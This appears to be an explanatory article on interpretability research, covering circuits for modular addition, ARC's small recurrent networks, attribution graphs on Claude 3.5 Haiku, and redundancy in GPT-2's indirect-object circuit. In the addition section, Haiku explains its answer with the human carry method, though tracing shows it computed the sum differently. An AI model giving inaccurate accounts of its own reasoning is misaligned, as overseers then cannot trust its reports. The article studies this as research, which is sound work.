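This contains half the angle of the sum, and the first factor may be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle solves both problems. For example, 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock are opposite each other, but doubling either gives 2 o'clock, since 14 o'clock is the same as 2.

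Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos(2t), so ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version of the circuit based on this. For 8 + 6 on the clock face, it scores the right answer, 2, at 0.69, compared with 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1. The trained network uses a more complicated combination. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the neurons on every input, and sets out to explain how the neurons do it.

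The pizza has a weakness that makes it possible to detect. Its score for an answer c is about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

while the clock's score lacks the first factor. A pizza should therefore give strong answers when a and b are close together on its circle and weak ones when they are nearly opposite. The midpoint between 10 and 4 on the clock face is the centre itself, which lies on every line. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they isolated its main circles one at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle the network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. It also had three weaker circles with doubled frequencies, which work best on the pairs that the main circles handle worst. With all six, it got every sum right.

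### When does each one appear?

Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention ranging from fully fixed to fully learned. Networks with mostly fixed attention behaved like the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly learned attention behaved like the Clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched from Pizza to Clock. They suggest that the algorithm depends on whether attention or the other layers do more of the computation.

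Many of their networks fit neither description. Among the one-layer networks that got every validation example right, about 34% arranged the numbers in circles by a strict test. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute even the distinction between clocks and pizzas. They studied all the neurons with the same frequency as a group, before ReLU is applied. A typical neuron's total is

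cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θᵦ + φ′),

where θₐ and θᵦ are the angles of the two inputs, and φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. They prove that if the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group contains only the information in the midpoint, as in the pizza. If the shifts are independent, the group keeps both positions separately.

In hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal with both fixed and learned attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and found the same disc of midpoints in both. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

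That may be right about the pure clock, but the two kinds of network still differ. In their appendices, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report small but statistically significant differences in the shifts. They report a larger difference in a measure from Zhong and colleagues, which compares how the output responds to small changes in a and in b. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also have a component that depends directly on a + b, as the clock requires. These networks may therefore mix the two methods, a possibility Zhong and colleagues already raised.

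Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that when a network receives the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, its neurons keep both positions and its activations depend much less on the distance between a and b. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) also used side-by-side inputs, and trained networks with many learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced a circular algorithm, and none produced a pizza. So the pizza seems to appear when the architecture combines the two numbers before any neuron can process them separately.

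Whether these are different algorithms also depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number in that range has both remainders.

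The networks do something similar with approximate lists. In the example above, frequency 14 gives high scores to 37 and also to 29 and 45, and the other frequencies eliminate the wrong candidates. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their account holds for both clocks and pizzas because it concerns what each frequency contributes, not how the neurons compute it. That may be enough to explain why the answers are right, but predicting which sums will fail after damage requires knowing how the neurons do the computation, because a damaged pizza should fail first on pairs that are nearly opposite.

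### The second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, released *AlgZoo* in January 2026, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC offers them as test cases for researchers who hope to understand networks completely. It has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given 3, 5, 2, such a network should pick the first position.

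These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time. At each step, every neuron computes a weighted sum of the new number and all the neurons' previous values, then applies ReLU. After the last number, the network outputs a score for each position.

The smallest network ARC describes has two neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and must find the second-largest, which in this case is the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. After it reads the first number, x, one neuron holds ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), so together they preserve x even when it is negative. After it reads the second number, y, they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The first is positive when x is smaller, and the second is positive when y is smaller.

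The trained version works much the same way but makes a mistake about once in 13,000 sequences. ARC could derive this rate from the weights. The weights divide the possible inputs into six regions, and in each region the difference between the two scores is a weighted sum of the inputs. The answer is always right in four of the regions. The errors occur in the other two, because the weights on the two numbers match only to about one part in 2,000 there.

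The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region would already take too many steps to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network, and its analysis led to a hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate.

### Old records and improvements

ARC has not fully understood a network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. It did find a readable part. Using rounded weights, and writing N2 for neuron 2, the updates are:

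- new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)
- new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)
- new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

Here x is the new number, and the values on the right are from the previous step. All neurons start at 0. On the inputs 3, 5, 2, they give:

| Input | N2 | N4 | N2 + N4 | N7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the *old record*, the largest number before the latest one. Neuron 4 holds the *improvement*, the amount by which the latest number exceeds that record. Their sum is the largest number so far. Neuron 7 holds the *shortfall*, the amount by which the latest number falls below the largest so far.

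A person would probably store the maximum as one number, but the network splits it into the old record and the improvement on it because its neurons all update at once. Computing the improvement takes one step, so the network can't add it to the old record until the next. A single ReLU neuron can compute the improvement of a over b, since ReLU(a − b) equals max(a, b) − b, and adding b then gives the larger number.

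Neuron 6 is less obvious. It computes ReLU(N2 − x), using the old record without the improvement. After 3, 5, 2 its value is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Adding back the latest input, 2, gives 3, the largest input when we leave out the 5. In general, neuron 6 gives the maximum of all inputs except the second-latest, minus the latest input. Neuron 1 uses neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 to do the same but leaves out the third-latest input instead. After 3, 5, 2 its value is 3, and adding back the 2 gives 5, the maximum when we leave out the first 3.

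These features are useful because leaving out an input changes the maximum only when that input is the largest, and the second-largest then becomes the maximum. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima with 99% accuracy.

The formulas miss a few cases. ReLU never gives a negative value, so each maximum also includes 0. ARC tests the networks on numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative, and in about 1.1% of sequences of ten, fewer than two numbers are positive. In those sequences, taking the maximum without the largest number gives 0 instead of the second-largest number.

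### The other eleven neurons

ARC's explanation covers five neurons. Most of the other 11 have many substantial connections, so no small group of them can be studied on its own. The hand-built network doesn't help much, since it has six more neurons than the trained one and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to parts of it. The rounded weights also introduce errors that grow as the formulas become more complicated.

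ARC wants an explanation good enough to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights. For the same amount of computation, the estimate should be at least as close as one from running the network on random examples. For most of the larger networks in the collection, ARC says it would consider meeting this standard a major breakthrough. ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting.

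Readers of ARC's post have tried to explain more of the network, in quite different terms. One reader fitted the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The fit was good, but its coefficients changed depending on how long ago the largest number appeared. The fit describes how the neurons behave, whereas ARC's formulas follow from the weights.

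Another reader set every input to zero except the largest two, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests its usual errors come from interference by the other eight inputs. Removing almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, so the 11 unexplained neurons are probably needed.

In another account, the combined state of all 16 neurons moves along a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and the output weights turn the position on the spiral into scores. A shift about a quarter as large distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest comes first. Later work in the same discussion fixed the pattern of active and inactive neurons, which reduces the network to a series of matrix multiplications. Three directions explained 94–98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number came first, and one direction explained 87–93% when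 the second-largest did.

These accounts might fit together, since leave-one-out maxima could form part of a spiral. But nobody in the discussion had shown how, or had derived the accuracy from the weights as ARC asks. The spiral account also describes where the activations go but, unlike the account using "old record" and "improvement", doesn't explain why those weights should find the second-largest number.

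### Cheap for the network, strange to people

Researchers can explain the binary adder well but ARC's network only in part, although the two are almost the same size, with 422 and 432 parameters. The modular addition network has roughly 226,000 weights and is also much better understood than ARC's. Size therefore matters less than whether someone has found mathematics that fits the network. The comparison is a little unfair to ARC, which set itself a harder test. Nobody has asked whether Primozic's account could predict the error rate of an imperfect binary adder.

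Modular multiplication shows how much the right mathematics can help. When researchers analysed these networks with the same waves as for addition, the networks appeared to use every frequency, and the algorithm looked less interpretable. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the network was using a different order of the numbers. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. If we replace each number with its exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and the network uses only a few frequencies, as it does for addition. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) make a similar claim about networks that compute Boolean expressions. These networks look inscrutable because features share neurons, but the pattern of positive and negative weights helps to separate the features.

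These algorithms look strange partly because the operations that are easy for networks differ from those that are easy for people. An eight-bit adder made from the full adders described earlier needs 34 gates, and its carry passes through the positions one at a time. This feels natural to people because they can write down a digit and move on. A neuron can add 16 weighted inputs at once, so it can easily turn both numbers into a single quantity. Few people would choose to add by evaluating sine waves, but this was easy for Primozic's network because the wave was built into its neurons.

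Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which can affect the kind of circuit a network learns. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) contrasts the trigonometric circuit, which generalises, with one that memorises the examples. As Sager and colleagues summarise the argument, weight decay favours the trigonometric circuit because that circuit produces stronger outputs for the same total size of weights. The penalty doesn't depend on how many ideas a person needs to follow the circuit.

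The learning rule can also change the circuit without changing the algorithm. In one of Sager and colleagues' networks, the standard method spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 of 256 neurons. When they made the learning signals equally strong for every neuron, the number rose to about 254. Accuracy on new examples fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, but the network still used the same circular algorithm. A reader who counted neurons would think the second network was doing something more complicated.

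The evidence that networks tend to learn efficient operations is suggestive but not conclusive. The experiments that varied attention come closest to testing this directly, but researchers now disagree about how much the algorithm changed. Small networks might also be more likely to learn such operations than large ones, which have room for less efficient solutions. However, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a full-sized language model, also adds numbers by representing them on circles, with periods that include 2, 5, 10 and 100.

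## Do language models compute in steps a person would recognise?

A language model has billions of weights, so nobody can examine them all as Primozic did with the binary adder. Researchers usually trace how the model produced one output instead. Some traces contain steps that anyone could have guessed, such as identifying Dallas as a city in Texas and then naming Austin as the state's capital. Others look unfamiliar, even when the task is to add two small numbers.

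### How to make an attribution graph

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published two connected papers on this kind of tracing in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. The method has seven steps and produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that influenced one another on a single prompt.

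1. **Train a transcoder.** Neurons in a language model are often polysemantic, so the researchers train a separate set of features to reproduce the output of the model's multi-layer perceptrons. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to that layer's output and to every later layer's. Training penalises inaccurate reproduction and also penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token (a word or piece of a word).
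2. **Put it in the model.** The transcoder replaces the perceptrons, and the attention heads stay as they are. In a smaller, 18-layer model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers run the original model and add back whatever the transcoder missed. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. On this prompt, the corrected replacement now gives exactly the original's output.
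4. **Calculate the connections.** With attention frozen, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the earlier activations. The connection from feature s to feature t has strength aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight from s to t. To take invented numbers, if "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", the connection has strength 2. If "say a capital" contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.
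5. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers keep the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output, whether direct or through other features. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes may remain.
6. **Name and group the features.** For each feature, the researchers look at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. They then write a label and combine features with similar roles into one box. They do this by hand, because no automatic grouping they tried was good enough.
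7. **Test the graph on the original model.** They suppress one group of features, often by reversing the sign of its activation, and check whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

Step 7 is essential because steps 1 to 6 describe the replacement, which may not work the same way as the original. Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why it moved.

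### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas features and the "say a capital" group then both promote "Austin".

These steps are easy to recognise, and the interventions support the view that the model uses them. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave words that weren't capitals. They also ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the original prompt with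 these, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. A reader who knows the two steps could have predicted it without tracing any weights. But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model takes a shortcut at the same time. The California test shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier studies of such questions also found the two-step route in some cases but not others.

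### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had begun the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then choose a rhyme, which is possible because a language model writes one token at a time.

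Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit". The same intervention at other positions had no effect. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. So the model had apparently selected a likely ending first and then written a line that led to it, as many human poets do.

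In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One attempt with "rabbit" ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the features represent some of the word's meaning as well as its sound. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

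### Two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph splits into two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to numbers near 36 and numbers near 60, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. One of its features responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95.

People learn to add the ones, carry if necessary and then add the tens. Haiku's method needs no separate carry, because it estimates the whole sum. The method works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five leaves only one candidate. Here the estimate is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. By the same reasoning, a poor estimate with a correct last digit would give an answer that is wrong by ten.

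Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths separately. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which kept the estimate but had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced how it produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. The lookup for 6 and 9 somewhat resembles the first step in the reply, but they found nothing that matched the carrying. Their explanation is that the model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add separately. It can therefore give a good description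 of how people add that doesn't accurately describe its own method.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network can't use a single feature to pick out sums ending in 5 directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and activates if the total is positive. It should activate for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5, so the totals for these two pairs must be positive. Swapping the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. These pairs use the same four contributions, so their totals add up to the same positive amount as the first two, and at least one of them must be positive. The feature will then also activate for a sum of 4 or 6. A network of this kind therefore needs an intermediate step, and lookup features provide one by detecting particular pairs of digits.

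The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is a good name because it helps a reader predict what the feature will do in quite different text.

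### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate is rough because it depends on what the researchers found satisfying, and because they didn't draw the prompts at random from everything people ask a model to do.

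Frozen attention is a common cause of failure. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B. According to the graph, it chose B because a feature for text that follows "(b)" was active on the right answer. The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, which is the main thing to explain.

The Dallas, rhyme and addition cases therefore show that recognisable steps exist in a production model, but not how common they are. On the other three-quarters of prompts, the model might use equally simple steps that the method can't find, or it might use no such steps.

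### Heuristics and helices

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe arithmetic in language models quite differently. They studied four models with problems such as 226 − 68, and used ablation to find a circuit with an average score of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) in the middle and later layers were enough to compute the answers.

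Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. For example, one activates on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when an operand falls within a certain range. An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule of this kind. Each rule only adds a little support to some candidate answers, and the correct answer usually gets the most in total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

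To test the idea, they removed all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several rules supporting each answer. They also examined the model's errors. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support. So even if every rule is readable, someone with the full list would still have to add up the rules' contributions to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

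Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first studied how models represent numbers. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they could describe the activations for a number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle forms a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

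They then replaced a model's activations for one number with this nine-part helix and measured how much that raised the right answer's score. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations, 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size, and 3.09 for a polynomial. The model therefore seems to use the information in the helix.

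Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds with a version of the clock algorithm for modular addition. Attention heads copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position in the text. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But the researchers couldn't isolate the computation that combines the two helices into one. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities like those in the small networks, and say the clock may be only one of several methods the model uses.

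| Account | Models | Problems | Main evidence | Missing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths for size and last digit (Ameisen and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer model | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | Suppressing one path leaves the other mostly intact | Whatever the transcoder misses |
| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | 91% of the most important neurons match a simple rule | How the rules fit together |
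| Helix and clock (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | The helix can stand in for the real activations | How two helices become one |

### Do these accounts conflict?

The heuristics study and the helix study both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain their disagreement. Much of the disagreement disappears because the helix describes how numbers are stored, while the heuristics describe when particular neurons respond to them. For example, a neuron can detect even numbers using the helix's circle with period 2.

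The circles also fit the two paths in Haiku. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Adding these and ignoring complete turns gives 0.5, which stands for a last digit of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 0.95 of a turn, which stands for 95. In principle this circle is enough to give the answer, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the other circle. If the activations are noisy, the circle with period 100 can provide the approximate sum and the circle with period 10 the exact last digit.

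Ameisen and colleagues make a similar comparison, and suggest that the heuristics are more organised than the word "bag" implies. Their features form a graph in which simple rules about the inputs feed into more precise rules about the answer. They also found features that waves describe poorly, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise found that the helix did worse than the statistical summary for multiplying by 1.5, dividing and solving a simple equation. The heuristics study covered multiplication and division as well as addition, so it may include methods that the helix doesn't capture.

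Researchers still disagree about whether these models add using one procedure or a collection of rules, and both accounts could be partly right. The disagreement is about how the neurons in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J combine the helices, a step nobody has isolated. If they use trigonometric identities, a person can understand the procedure from a few lines of mathematics. If thousands of narrow rules together approximate the same result, the mathematics describes the outcome, but nobody has found a shorter explanation of what the neurons do.

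### Looking up a fact

You can work out the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the numbers, but you can't work out an athlete's sport from their name. A model that reliably gives the right sport must have stored it. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain this kind of recall neuron by neuron, but did not fully succeed. They suggest it might be so difficult because a lookup table only has to return the right entry, so the values it computes on the way don't have to mean anything.

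Imagine a network that must remember the sports of four people. It assigns a number to each first name and each surname, and adds them:

| Person | First name | Surname | Total | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Reed | 3 | 2 | 5 | Basketball |
| Ann Cole | 3 | 11 | 14 | Tennis |
| Ben Reed | 7 | 2 | 9 | Tennis |
| Ben Cole | 7 | 11 | 18 | Basketball |

A later layer outputs "basketball" for totals of 5 and 18 and "tennis" for 9 and 14. The model needs some intermediate step, for the same reason as in addition. A single feature that activated for both Ann Reed and Ben Cole would also have to activate for Ann Cole or Ben Reed. But the number 14 has nothing to do with tennis or Ann Cole, and almost any other numbers would work as long as the four totals remained different.

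This circuit stores four facts under arbitrary codes. It is fully decodable, and its explanation is complete. Even someone who understood it perfectly couldn't predict a fifth person's sport, because the network never stored that fact. The best short description of the circuit is the table of names and sports, and describing the steps in between adds nothing to it.

The argument shows that the intermediate values don't have to be meaningful, but they still could be. Real facts also have some structure that a network could use to save space. For example, a surname may be a clue to someone's country.

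Later results support the argument about what happens inside a lookup, but not about its output. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and the other runs from Jordan's name to features for basketball. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other path. Rai and colleagues cite work by Chughtai and colleagues (2024) that found the same pattern more widely, with several independent mechanisms contributing to the recall of the correct fact.

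The basketball features are easy to read, but the features that recognise Jordan are less tidy. Ameisen and colleagues compare them with what *Fact Finding* reported. The group includes features for the name "Michael", for other celebrities and for unrelated ideas, and one feature responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. We would expect roughly this if the model had to tell names apart but the features it used didn't have to be meaningful.

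Texas is different because the model can use it for many other questions about Dallas. If later parts of a network use the same intermediate value for several purposes, that value is under some pressure to have a stable meaning. But the graph doesn't explain how the model gets from Dallas to Texas, and that step may be a lookup as opaque as the one for athletes. The features for pairs of digits are also lookups, but there are only 100 pairs and the digits already have names, so people can read the whole table.

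None of these cases is a direct test. They come from a few prompts and rely on a transcoder trained to produce sparse features, which may make a lookup seem more orderly than it is in the model's own neurons.

### One task, several mechanisms

Lindsey and colleagues found that several paths contributed to a single answer in Haiku on almost every prompt they studied. A model may also handle different examples of the same task in different ways. When researchers look for "the" circuit for a task, they usually average over many examples, and so assume that the model handles them all in the same way.

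Rai and colleagues, who found one high-scoring circuit for a mixture of two unrelated tasks, also created variants of single tasks. For example, they used three people instead of two in the sentences about Mary and John, or replaced the names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Across four tasks and three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants.

In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two did, and in the remaining 7, neither did. Scores could drop a lot on the other variant. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, had to recall which object was in a box, the circuit for the first object mentioned scored 0.93 when the answer was the first object but only 0.27 when it was the eighth.

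The 7 pairs are the best evidence for different mechanisms. They all come from the sentences about people and the questions about boxes, not from addition. The 86 pairs are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other plus some extra parts. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers could also add two, but a circuit for adding two couldn't add three. Each circuit also kept only the top 5% of the model's connections, so some of the failures might come from leaving out a connection just below the cut-off.

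Rai and colleagues then grouped examples by which connections mattered most for each one, without giving the program each example's variant. For all seven pairs, the two variants mostly ended up in different groups. In four of the pairs, the circuits for the groups also clearly worked on different variants. When the researchers divided the examples at random instead, this happened in only two pairs. For pairs in which at least one circuit had worked on the other variant, the grouping often did no better than chance.

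This makes it harder to say what counts as a recognisable step. A person would see asking for the first object and asking for the eighth as the same task, and would expect one explanation to cover both. But the model may use two mechanisms, each with its own simple explanation, and a third explanation may be needed for how it comes to use one or the other.

### Putting internal states into words

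Researchers come up with labels such as "Texas" or "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" by comparing many examples. Some methods try to get words from the model's activations more directly. Barez and colleagues survey several, including Patchscopes, which uses the language model itself to explain an activation, and LatentQA, which trains a language model to describe activations in words. The logit lens, the oldest and simplest method they cover, treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it were the final one and reads off which words it would make more likely.

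Nikankin and colleagues used the logit lens on their arithmetic neurons. It worked well for neurons that respond to both numbers in a problem, since these often promote plausible answers directly. It was less useful for neurons that respond to only one of the numbers. These often pass information to later layers, so the answer may not be among the words they favour. The problems that activate them can still reveal their role. An internal state that doesn't translate into sensible words may be meaningless, or it may affect something other than the next word.

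A sensible label for a feature can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature that someone might label "say 'during'" was active in only some of the contexts, so a reader who relied on the label would sometimes expect the feature to be active when it isn't.

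Arithmetic is unusual in that researchers can check a feature's label against all 10,000 sums. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found that they had mislabelled several features after reading ordinary text examples. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum that ends in 5. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one fits 37 + 58. For features that concern refusals or other less exact subjects, researchers have no complete list of cases on which to catch such a mistake.

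## What does redundancy do to an explanation?

Redundancy, where components repeat, back up or cancel each other's effects, can hide parts of a circuit. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several paths usually contribute to a single answer. If any one of them would be enough, ablating one may not change the answer, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Redundancy also makes it harder to say what an explanation should include.

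### Two parts, either of which is enough

Suppose that components A and B are both active on some input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is active. If we remove either one alone, the output stays at 1 because the other is still active. If we remove both, it falls to 0. The table compares this case with one where the output needs both components and one where each component adds a half.

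| How the output depends on A and B | Drop without A | Drop without B | Sum of the two drops | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each adds a half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Testing one component at a time gives the right total only in the last row. It misses both components when either one is enough on its own, and it counts the same loss twice when both are needed.

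The effect on pruning depends on the method. A method that scores every component in the intact model and keeps the highest-scoring ones will drop both A and B. A method that removes components permanently, one at a time, will remove A and then keep B, because the output now depends on B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Either way, the resulting circuit works but doesn't show that the other component exists.

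Researchers can also run the test in reverse by ablating both components and then restoring one. Restoring A brings back the whole output if either component is enough, but none of it if both are needed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) that combines both tests to find redundant paths. Testing every combination isn't practical in a real model. Even GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 2^144 possible sets.

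### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known case of redundancy comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". The paper measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

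Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to keep later heads from attending to "John". Three *name movers* then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers ran the circuit alone, it kept 87% of the logit difference.

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads produce the answer. Wang and colleagues searched again with the name movers gone and found other heads that now raised the score of the right name. They selected the eight with the largest effects and called them *backup name movers*. Two other heads lowered the score of the right name even in the intact model. They called these *negative name movers* and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

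Wang and colleagues also proposed a test for missing parts. If a circuit C contains everything that the full model M uses for the task, removing any set of heads K from both should have the same effect on both. They therefore want

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every K, where F is the average logit difference. Their circuit did well when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst K, they found sets that gave a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Something important was still missing.

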